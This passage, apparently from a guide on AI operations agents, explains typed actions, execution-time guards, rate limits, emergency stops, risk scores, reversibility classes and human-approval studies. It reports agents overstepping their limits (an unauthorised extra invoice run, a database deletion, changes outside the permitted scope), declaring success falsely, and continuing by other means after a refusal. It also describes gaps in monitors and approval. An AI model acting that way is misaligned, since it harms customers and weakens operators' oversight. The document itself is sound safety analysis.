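One experiment suggests that limiting an agent to a list of allowed actions makes a large difference by itself. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, had a language model repair faults in a test application, first with free choice of commands and then with only five typed actions. With free choice, the application recovered in 64% of trials, and the repairs degraded 25.6% of the services that had been working. With typed actions, recovery rose to 78% and the share of working services degraded fell to 14.2%.

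A typed action can still be too general. `set_config`, which accepts any setting and any value, would let the shop's agent bypass the cache by setting its age limit to zero. The shop could replace it with `set_cache_age`, which accepts only values within the schema's range. The agent's list of actions will then sometimes lack the right repair, and the agent will have to hand the problem to a person.

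### A dry run

A dry run reports what a command would change without changing it. Google requires every system that its agents use to accept the input `dry_run=true`, so the agent, the safety software and any human reviewer can see the predicted result before anything changes.

A dry run usually predicts only the direct effect. For a cache clear, it may count the entries correctly without showing that the database can't handle the queries that will follow. To predict that, it would also need the current traffic and the database's capacity. A tool that ignores inputs it doesn't recognise is more dangerous, because it could treat `dry_run=true` as an ordinary request and run the command. The shop should try the option on a test copy first.

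As with the basket job's preview, the system can also change between the dry run and the real command.

### A check at the moment of execution

Suppose the agent reads that last night's invoice job failed and that it has approval to restart it. While the agent is planning, something changes. There are three common ways for software to decide whether the restart may still go ahead, and they respond differently:

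| Change while the agent plans | Is a restart still safe? | Guard that blocks after any change anywhere | Guard that blocks if the job's record changed | Guard that rechecks the conditions for a restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A colleague restarts the job | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone adds a note to the job's record | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| An unrelated program logs a message | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

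Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested such guards on 16 operations, including restarting a job, deleting a file and granting a role. They ran the operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and had another program change the data just before each write. Without a guard, 45.5% of writes were unsafe. That figure depends on the mix of harmful and harmless changes the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often unsafe writes happen in a real company.

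Checking first and writing afterwards was no better in this test, because the other program made its change between the two steps. All three guards combine the check and the write in one indivisible step, and none let through an unsafe write under the conditions they were built for. When the researchers let changes arrive at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with the separate check, compared with up to 66% with no guard. A simple check just before writing therefore removes most of the risk, but on a busy system another change will occasionally arrive between the check and the write.

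The guards differed in how many good actions they blocked. When a change was harmless, the guard triggered by any change blocked every write, the guard triggered only by changes to the affected record blocked 80%, and the guard that rechecks the conditions blocked none. Over the whole scripted test, 74.4% of attempts completed the task safely with the condition guard, 38.1% with the record guard and 29.0% with the any-change guard.

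However, the condition guard checks only the conditions somebody has written down. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that weren't on its list, such as another job starting to use a file just before the agent deletes it. The condition guard let all five through every time. The two cruder guards caught three of them, because in those cases the record had changed.

Adding the missing condition didn't fully solve the file problem either. When the deletion began while the other job was still saving its claim on the file, the new check read slightly outdated data, and the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials. These deletions stopped only after the researchers made both programs take the same lock before touching the file.

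For the shop, this suggests using the condition guard for frequent actions with well-understood rules, such as restarting a failed job. The record guard may be better for rare and destructive actions, because an unnecessary block only means checking the record again, while the shop could lose its data if a condition is missing. The shop could also combine the two guards.

The record guard compares the version number the agent expects with the record's current one. When the software recorded the expected number as the agent read the data, there were no unsafe writes. When the models supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had just seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version.

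Whether an agent retries a blocked action depends heavily on the error message. In this part of the study, no retry was safe. When the message said only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried in 48.2% of cases. Supplying the current data cut this to 26.6%. The rate fell to 5.2% when the message said that a condition had failed and included the current data, and to 1.6% when it named the exact condition. An operator who wants the agent to stop should therefore have the error say "job is already running" instead of "version conflict".

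When asked how confident they were, the models gave 87% of their proposals the highest rating, and their ratings barely separated safe actions from unsafe ones. These were small open models of up to 31 billion parameters, and stronger ones may judge better or retry less. The guards don't depend on the model's judgement, as long as software supplies the version number.

### Limits on speed

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period. A circuit breaker blocks further actions when a measurement shows trouble and lets them resume once the trouble has passed. Google applies both to its agents to stop runaway loops.

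In the shop, a circuit breaker could block cache clears whenever the database receives more than 1,000 queries a second, twice its usual load. After clearing a tenth of the cache, the agent would have to wait until enough entries had returned to bring the load back down to that limit. The breaker would also stop an agent from clearing more of the cache because it took errors as a sign of more bad entries.

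A limit on agents' actions has to cover all agents together. If ten agents may each clear a tenth of the cache in an hour, together they can empty it in that hour. At Google, the underlying tools enforce global limits and check that there is enough spare capacity, whether the request comes from an agent or a person. This is meant to prevent any single caller from taking down production through these tools.

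Neither kind of limit helps against one very large action. PocketOS lost its database to a single call, which any sensible rate limit would have allowed. The size of each action needs its own cap, which may have to be zero for deletions.

### An emergency stop

Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw all agents' permission to act without approval. The last option is useful in a large, confusing outage because the agents can still investigate and propose repairs while people make the changes.

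The mechanism for stopping an agent has to work outside the agent, because one that depends on the model reading an instruction to stop may fail just when the model is behaving oddly. Mascellino reports that the NCSC advises organisations to be able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting their network access and their connection to the computers that run the model. ASD and its partners add that agents shouldn't be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs.

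Disconnecting the agent doesn't stop what it has already started. The shop's invoice job runs on the scheduler, so it would keep charging customers after the agent was disconnected. The stop button must also halt the agent's scheduled jobs and any rollout in progress. It can't replace the earlier limits, because a person needs time to notice a problem, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

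### How Google combines the limits

Google divides the work between two systems. AI Operator, the in-house agent, investigates alerts and proposes repairs, but it can't run them. A separate control layer called Actus does that. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, a repair goes through these steps:

1. AI Operator receives an alert, runs several investigations in parallel and settles on a likely cause.
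2. Actus offers a filtered list of tools, such as moving traffic away from a group of servers or adding capacity.
3. AI Operator submits its choice. Actus fills in the details and turns the request into a concrete plan.
4. Actus does a dry run, confirms that the action is aimed at an open incident, and looks for other actions in progress that might conflict with it.
5. If the risk looks high or production is in an unusual state, Actus withdraws the agent's freedom to act alone and sends the plan to an engineer.
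6. Actus carries out the plan and keeps checking the infrastructure until it can tell whether the action succeeded.
7. AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, the agent investigates again.

An action that is allowed without approval in the morning may need approval in the evening. Taking a group of servers out of service is usually harmless when traffic is light, but at a regional peak the remaining servers may be unable to handle the load. Google's risk assessment also includes the time of day, other incidents, software releases in progress, and how much more unreliability is acceptable for the service.

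This division lets Google replace the model without changing the limits. A new model may reason differently, but its requests go through the same checks. The division also makes Actus critical, because a fault in it could block every repair or approve a bad one.

Actus can't check whether the diagnosis is right. If AI Operator identifies the wrong server as the cause, restarting that server may pass every check without fixing the problem. Google's engineers describe an incident that the agent misdiagnosed and failed to resolve. Their paper is good evidence of how a large company builds such a system, but it is weak evidence of how well the system works because it doesn't report how often Actus stopped an action or how often an approved action caused harm.

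### GuardedAct's score

Google doesn't publish a formula for its risk score, but Cai and colleagues publish one for GuardedAct, a system they described in September 2026. Given a diagnosis, a language model in the system proposes repairs from a list of five typed actions: restart a service, drain it (let it finish its work while new requests go elsewhere), shift traffic, limit the rate of requests, or roll back a configuration.

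GuardedAct tries each proposal in a simulated copy of the application. Simple stand-ins for the services replay the last five minutes of measurements, and the simulator then follows the effects of the action for 60 simulated seconds. From the result it calculates the blast radius of action a:

B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a)

The sum covers the services within three steps of the target on the service dependency map. The weight w(s) is service s's share of traffic, from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated minute during which action a degrades that service. A service counts as degraded if its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer than before, or if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

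Suppose the shop has separate services for search and checkout, and a restart would affect both. Search has a weight of 0.8 and is affected for a quarter of the minute, which adds 0.2 to the blast radius. Checkout has a weight of 0.5 and is affected for 40% of the minute, which adds another 0.2. The restart's total blast radius is therefore 0.4.

The second formula combines this with how easily people can undo the action, and gives what Cai and colleagues call rollback confidence:

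RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) · (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the current incident. The reversibility r depends only on the type of action, and the researchers set its values from 30 hand-labelled past recoveries. GuardedAct runs an action automatically if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person.

If the model proposes the restart along with a configuration rollback that has a blast radius of 0.8, then Bmax is 0.8. The restart has an r of 0.1, so it scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and has to wait. The rollback has twice the blast radius, but its r is 0.9, so it scores 1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.90 and runs at once.

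This may be reasonable, since operators can reverse the configuration rollback more easily. But the formula has some odd consequences. Rearranging it gives the largest blast radius at which each type of action still runs automatically:

| Action | Reversibility r | Largest blast radius that still runs automatically |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | No limit |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | 73% of Bmax |
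| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 57% of Bmax |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% of Bmax |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of Bmax |

A configuration rollback can never score below 0.90, so it always runs, even if the simulator predicts that it will degrade every service in the shop.

When the model proposes only one action, that action's blast radius, B, doesn't affect the decision. B equals Bmax, so B / Bmax is 1 and the score is r. A restart proposed on its own scores 0.10 whether it would slow one minor service for a second or take down the checkout for a minute.

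The score also depends on the other proposals. If the model adds a drastic action with a blast radius of 1.0 to the list, Bmax rises to 1.0 and the restart scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64. GuardedAct then runs the restart without approval, although it is no safer than before.

Using a fixed Bmax, for instance one based on the worst past incident, would prevent the last two problems. GuardedAct already labels each action as low, medium or high risk by comparing its blast radius with 50 past incidents, but the decision formula doesn't use the label. Sending every high-risk action to a person would also catch the large configuration rollbacks.

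### GuardedAct's test results

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a small social network that runs as 30 containers (isolated copies of programs). They introduced each of five faults 100 times: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, an invalid rate limit and an unreliable network connection. Collateral damage fell from 25.6% when the model ran its own commands to 5.2% with GuardedAct, and the recovery rate rose from 64% to 87.4%. GuardedAct sent 35% of actions to people.

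The typed list accounts for more than half of the reduction, since it had already brought collateral damage down to 14.2%. The rest came from the simulation, the score and the human reviewers, and the test can't completely separate their effects.

The reported recovery times leave almost no time for human review. Recovery took 61.4 seconds on average with GuardedAct and 52.6 seconds with typed actions alone. The simulation took 8.2 seconds per action, which accounts for almost all of the difference. People reviewed a third of the actions, yet little more than half a second on average remains for that review. The paper doesn't describe the reviewers, and real engineers would need minutes, especially at night.

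Two of the other results are hard to reconcile. In one experiment, removing the score's threshold, so that every action ran automatically, lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points. The researchers attribute this drop to risky actions causing further failures. In another experiment, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 raised recovery from 65% to 94%, while the share of actions sent to people fell from 80% to 5%.

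At a threshold of 0.3, GuardedAct already runs 95% of actions automatically. Removing the threshold affects only the other 5%, which could hardly account for the implied drop in recovery from 94% to around 70%. Typed actions with neither simulation nor a threshold reached 78%, so removing one safeguard apparently did more harm than removing both. The experiments may have differed in some way that the paper doesn't mention. Without an explanation, it is unclear whether the threshold helps or hinders recovery.

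The evidence that it reduces harm is more consistent. As the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to under 2%. Operators therefore have to choose between less damage and fewer interruptions for their staff. The researchers recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70.

The simulator can miss slow failures because it predicts only one minute ahead. For example, GitHub's shortened cache refresh time caused no visible trouble for two days. The simulator also needs a complete map of which services depend on each other, which few companies keep up to date. Like Actus, it can't detect a wrong diagnosis if the proposed action looks harmless.

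None of the five actions clears a cache, starts a job or applies a new setting. To add a cache clear, somebody would have to choose its r value. This should probably be low, because nobody can restore the deleted copies, but then the formula would always send a lone cache clear to a person. That would be a nuisance when only one kettle's entry needs clearing. A separate typed action for clearing one entry, with its own rule, would avoid this.

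### How much access governments recommend

The six agencies that issued the joint guidance, including ASD, are more cautious than the companies that sell operations agents. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Clearing one product from a shop's cache might qualify, but starting the job that charges customers wouldn't. Until standards and tests mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

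In July 2026, ASD (2026) said that an organisation can start an agent on low-risk tasks and expand its privileges from there. Australia's Information Security Manual has since become stricter about individual actions. It used to recommend that AI applications flag for human approval the actions that each organisation defined as risky. ASD's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026) now recommends that applications require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action.

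Britain's NCSC warns organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent, because these can fail or an agent may get around them. The NCSC issued this advice after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, and is still working on formal guidance to replace it.

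## When can an agent make a change without asking a person?

Australia's advice to require approval before any high-impact action leaves the kitchen shop to work out which actions those are. The answer for each one depends on how reliably the agent performs it, how much of a mistake the shop can undo, and what it costs to ask a person. Asking is worthwhile if

p · c · L > A

Here, p is the chance that the agent's proposed action is wrong, c is the chance that a reviewer notices, and L is the loss that remains after the shop has undone what it can. A is the loss from asking, including the reviewer's time and any damage that continues while the agent waits. No shop knows these numbers exactly, but researchers have begun to measure how often agents fail and how often reviewers notice.

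### How often agents repair a fault

On SREGym's 90 problems, agents repaired the fault in 40.4% to 78.5% of attempts, including repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis. Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, had the highest rate when running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clark and colleagues attribute this to its ability to undo a failed repair and try another. Trial and error may be fine for fixing a wrong setting, but an agent should not run the invoice job that way.

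It also means more changes to a live system. Stratus averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. It both diagnosed and repaired 63.7% of problems taken from earlier benchmarks, but only 17.9% of those involving new kinds of failure, such as disk errors and metastable failures.

The results in SRE-Marathon are far worse. Each run contains about sixty overlapping faults, and scoring gives equal weight to linking alerts to a fault, locating its cause and repairing it. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100. A fixed table of rules with no AI had the highest repair rate, fixing 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

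Tian and colleagues also measured how many user requests failed or were slow, compared with a run in which nobody intervened. The results ranged from 77% to 151% of that baseline, so some agents left users worse off than no agent. One agent design resulted in 151% of the baseline with the model Kimi K2.5 and 94% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

The two benchmarks differ mainly in how much the agent has to do at once. SREGym gives the agent one failure scenario and up to 30 minutes. In SRE-Marathon, the agent must find the faults from a stream of alerts and has only minutes to repair each one. When Tian and colleagues gave one agent only five faults and left them in place until the end of the run, it repaired half of them. It repaired 18% with ten faults and 0.6% in the full runs. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the workload may not explain the whole drop.

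SRE-Marathon also used low-cost models, on a budget of less than $8 a run, so its results are a poor guide to what the best agents of late 2026 can do. They are still a useful warning about large outages, when alerts arrive faster than an agent can handle them.

### Knowing when to stop

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 tasks built from faults in an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat application. The agent had an hour for each task. A repair counted only if the service was healthy under traffic afterwards, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent had changed nothing outside its permitted scope.

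The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. Across all 3,000 trials, the average for each model ranged from 26% to 59%.

In 55% of the trials with usable records, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, yet 41% of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog was still draining. In most of the others, the agent spoiled its own repair. Some agents fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it past the allowed maximum. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and multiplied the cost by 2.3.

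Asking a person before the change wouldn't prevent an agent from declaring success too early, because that mistake comes afterwards. Software has to keep checking the service to catch it. In 448 failures, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. A narrow credential would protect against such changes better than a reviewer, because it would block them every time, while a reviewer might miss some.

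Human specialists can do much better, at least on databases. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

These figures are all averages over difficult faults, but the shop needs to know how reliable its agent is at one action. An agent that repairs 60% of hard faults might clear the right cache entry 999 times out of 1,000. To be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, the shop would need to see about 300 clears in a row without a mistake, because an agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a 5% chance of managing that (0.99^300). For an error rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000. The agent could clear the cache that many times in a few months, but it will probably never restore a database often enough for the shop to be this confident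 about its restores.

### Five classes of reversibility

A 60% success rate may be good enough if the shop can easily reverse the failures. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five Reversibility Classes for the actions of AI agents, each with a default rule:

| Class | What can be undone | Default rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
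| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone |

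An action counts as R1 only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent already has permission to restore it, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it. An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. An action that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4.

The shop might classify its own actions like this:

| Action | Class | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
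| Clear the kettle's cache entry | R2 | One database query produces an equivalent entry |
| Clear the whole cache at a busy hour | R3 | The database may overload, and a person then has to shed load |
| Start a report job that writes a private file | R1 | The agent can delete the file before anyone outside sees it |
| Start the invoice job | R4 | Refunds offset the charges, but nobody can recall the emails |
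| Turn on gift card sales with a flag | R2 | The agent can turn the flag off, and the shop can refund any cards already sold |

A flag is a setting that turns a feature on or off. Two flags can look identical in the configuration store but belong in different classes. A flag that switches off the login check would be at least R3 because it affects access to customers' accounts, while one that makes customers' orders public would be R4.

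The other actions depend on circumstances too. Clearing the whole cache in the middle of the night might be R2, because the database can then recover by itself. The report job becomes R4 if it also emails the report to suppliers. Waghmare and Sufi's software can take a call's inputs into account, whereas GuardedAct uses one reversibility value for each type of action.

The R2 rule doesn't have to make the agent ask a person before clearing each cache entry. The shop could approve a budget of, say, 20 entries an hour, and the agent would ask only when it needed to clear more.

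The invoice job is in R4, but the scheduler can start it every night without asking anyone. An R4 action is allowed when somebody has explicitly authorised it, and a person approved that schedule. The agent may not decide on an extra run by itself. The shop charged 40,000 customers twice because the agent started an extra run on its own.

Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action whose effects can be compensated for later can still do serious harm before then. If an agent turns on gift cards that charge customers ten times the cards' face value, the shop can refund the customers but will still lose some of them. So the agent needs a cap on the size of each action, even when the action is reversible.

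### Disagreement over the labels

Waghmare and Sufi also drafted a registry, with AI assistance, that classifies 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. It puts 333 of them in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, the registry classifies 57% as irreversible and only 24% as restorable or compensable. It doesn't measure how often agents use each tool.

The registry's labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample deliberately included all the registry's R1 and R2 tools, which are among the hardest to judge, so agreement across the whole registry might be better. Still, Sufi put only two tools in R1, where the registry had put 31 of the sampled tools. Sufi and the registry often differed over whether to count the possibility that an outsider had seen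 the change, and over who could carry out the recovery.

This wasn't an independent check either, because Sufi is a co-author. He approved an AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings, and Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that some of the suggestions contained mistakes.

The labels that MCP servers attach to their own tools aren't a good substitute for the registry's classes, partly because they can't represent compensation. Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels into reversibility classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the results differed from the registry's. For 20 tools, the converted label would let the agent act alone where the registry requires approval. For 41, it would require approval where the registry lets the agent act alone. For the shop's most-used actions, testing the undo on a copy of the system is safer than trusting either classification.

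### How many questions an agent would ask

A policy based on reversibility does not necessarily reduce how often an agent has to ask a person. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted the points at which an agent following their policy would have stopped to ask. In the 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, or about once every five actions. Under a crude rule of asking before every action except reading, it would have asked 1,895 times.

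Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question. The policy had no R2 budget in this test, and one would have reduced the number. The runs came from an old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing simulated office and customer service work, so the figures may be quite different for an agent that manages servers.

The policy was better than the crude rule at stopping attacks. In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their policy would have paused all 29 actions for approval, compared with 18 under the crude rule. It catches the other 11 only because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. If it treated such a visit as ordinary reading, it would also pause 18.

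Stopping an action to ask a person prevents harm only if the person refuses it. The replay couldn't test whether this would happen, because it included no assumptions about how people would answer.

### How carefully people read the requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. The company later tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers doing coding tasks with its agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

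Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check in which a model reviews each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

Adding the human reviewers to the automated check would have helped very little. The reviewers caught only six commands that the check had allowed, so both together would have stopped 89.6%.

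Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify turning on the automated check by default. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and an engineer whose own database was at risk would presumably read more carefully. But the results are consistent with ordinary use, where users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do object when there is something substantial to consider.

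Other studies found results that were better than 13.6% but still not good. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time.

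In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and sent the ones it found doubtful to people. It sent all seven, and people still approved them 46.1% of the time. So an automated check may work well up to the point where a person has to decide.

A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed most of the decisions until the assistant made a request, and people then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Yan's participants weren't engineers, and the assistant managed email and travel instead of servers, but an operations team could easily make the same mistake by writing a policy that mostly says "ask a person".

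### What the request shows

A person can only judge an agent's action if the agent asks first and the request shows what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files, and weaknesses in human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't tell users enough. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine command, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

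*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better request helps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request doesn't reveal that the file contains raw invoices.

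Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and a log of earlier steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

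Most of the improvement came from giving the volunteer reviewers more information. The further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance. Reviewers also refused more harmless requests with the fuller displays, which could block the right repair during an outage. Half the requests were unsafe, so the reviewers had far more reason to be suspicious than an engineer who sees a bad request once a month.

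If the shop's agent asks an engineer to approve a cache clear and shows only `clear_cache` with the scope "all", the engineer has little information to judge the request by. The agent should add that its task was to correct one kettle's price, and that the clear would send the database five times as many queries as it can handle.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new way of presenting an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but hardly changed their final accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people program with an agent that sometimes made deliberate mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often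 missed silent ones while remaining confident.

Many bad changes in production cause no visible problems at first. GitHub's shortened cache refresh time was one of these, and a reviewer who looked at it on the Saturday would probably have approved it.

### Google's levels of autonomy

Google doesn't make one decision about whether its agents may act alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels:

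| Level | What the software does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, manual | Monitors the system | Investigate, decide and act |
| L1, assisted | Also investigates and suggests a cause | Decide and act |
| L2, partial autonomy | Also carries out the change | Approve each plan first |
| L3, high autonomy | Also approves the change, in specific, well-defined situations | Handle unfamiliar problems |
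| L4, full autonomy | Handles the whole incident, including unfamiliar ones that need several steps | Nothing is reserved for them |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. An agent starts at L2 and must qualify for L3 separately in each kind of situation, so a good record of moving traffic doesn't qualify it for L3 when rolling back software.

Google measures that record by testing its agents every night on recent real incidents. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the repair that human experts confirmed, including details such as which version of which program to roll back. Google says an agent must show a sustained, statistically significant success rate before advancing, but doesn't publish the rate.

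Actus also withdraws this permission when conditions look risky, by lowering an L3 request to L2. This is sensible because the agent earned its record under more normal conditions. But production tends to behave strangely during large outages, when engineers are busiest, so the requests that most need careful reading may reach people with little time for it.

### The case for approving every change

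Many operators want a person to approve every production change, and benchmark results support this. The best configuration in Incident-Arena failed more than a third of its trials, and some agents in SRE-Marathon made incidents worse for users. A person may also know things that no tool reports, for example that a shop's biggest sale of the year starts at noon.

Operators can get much of an agent's benefit without letting it act. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that showing engineers a likely cause, which is only L1, cut the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%. Dashboards that automatically gather the evidence cut that time by about 44% for the incidents they support. Anthropic trusts its automated check more than the average user, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

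### The case for bounded autonomy

Supporters of bounded autonomy, which lets agents act alone within fixed limits, can argue that approval protects nobody if the reviewer clicks without reading. Frequent requests also lead people to turn off permission checks, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with those checks bypassed.

People can also be too slow. A cache stampede can overwhelm the shop's database in less than a second, but an engineer who has to wake up, find a laptop and read the request may need ten minutes.

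An automated check is faster than a person and doesn't get tired. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which Claude tried to kill programs across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The check flagged the commands before they ran. But it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's test, and users often have little control over how such a check decides. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and commercial agents, finds that in commercial agents an automated check is often the only alternative to constant permission requests.

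### Three of the shop's decisions in numbers

The disagreement is partly about how large A and c are. The table's values for p, L and A are invented but plausible. Its values for c come from two of the experiments, with 14% from Anthropic's testers and 76% from the volunteers with the best display.

| Action | p | L | Value of asking if c is 14% | Value of asking if c is 76% | Cost of asking (A) |
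| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear one cache entry | 1% | 5 | Less than 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Start the invoice job | 1% | 200,000 | 280 | 1,520 | 20 |
| Restart a web server during an outage | 10% | 5,000 | 70 | 380 | 3,000 |

The agent can clear a single cache entry without asking a person, however good the reviewer is. It should ask before starting the invoice job, even if the reviewer is poor, because a late invoice does the shop very little harm.

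The two camps disagree about the restart. The 3,000 cost of asking is based on the assumption that the outage costs 300 a minute and the engineer takes ten minutes to respond. If an engineer is already at the screen and answers within 30 seconds, asking costs only about 150. Asking is then worthwhile, but only if the reviewer is careful.

The formula doesn't account for how each request affects the next. If c falls from 17% to 5% over a session, as it did among Anthropic's testers, the later requests are worth less than a third as much as the early ones. Fifty requests about single cache entries could therefore lead a reviewer to approve the fifty-first without checking it carefully, even though it starts the invoice job.

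### Fewer and better questions

The shop should require approval only for the few actions that justify it. It can let the agent clear single cache entries up to a set limit, require approval for the invoice job and large cache clears, and forbid some actions outright. If the agent needs several steps, it can present one plan for approval, since users seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. The software should then restrict the agent to that plan and request approval again if anything changes.

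*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide when an agent can act without asking, suggests requiring stronger confirmation for actions that are irreversible or hard to recover from. It also cautions against taking repeated approval as a sign of trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. Software that gives an agent more freedom after 100 approvals in a row may be doing so only because the reviewer was tired.

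A refusal must also stop the agent from getting the same result another way. One practitioner in that study refused several requests, but the agent continued by other means, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit. If an engineer at the shop refuses a full cache clear, then for the rest of the task the software should also block the agent from setting the cache's age limit to zero.

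The shop can measure its own c with Anthropic's method. Once or twice a month, the software could show engineers a clearly harmful request that would do nothing if approved, and record whether they refuse it. If most of them approve it, the shop shouldn't count approval as a safeguard and should tighten the agent's credentials and caps instead.

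## How is a bad change undone?

Narrow credentials and careful reviewers will still let some bad changes through, so the kitchen shop has to be able to undo them. The method depends on what the agent changed, and each one relies on something the shop saved or built before the mistake:

| Mistake | Way back | Needed beforehand | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent sets the cache's age limit too high | Write the old value back | A record of the old value | Some customers saw old prices |
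| It turns on gift cards too early | Turn off the flag | Software that still works without the feature | Gift cards already sold |
| It installs a faulty version of the checkout program | Declare the earlier version again | The earlier declaration and a copy of that version | Orders that failed in between |
| It starts a job that deletes 85,000 baskets | Restore the database to the moment before | A backup and a log of all later changes | Time without baskets |
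| It charges customers twice | Send refunds | A record of every charge | Emails and annoyed customers |

### Settings, flags and declared states

An old setting is the easiest thing to restore if somebody recorded it. The software that makes the change should record the old value itself, just before writing the new one, because an agent can misreport a value it has just read. If the setting didn't exist before, the record has to show that, and undoing the change means deleting the setting.

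A feature flag lets the shop turn off gift cards without reinstalling older software. This takes seconds but only works if the rest of the shop still runs without the feature, so the shop should occasionally test with the flag off. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 began when engineers turned something off and triggered a bug that had been in the code for years.

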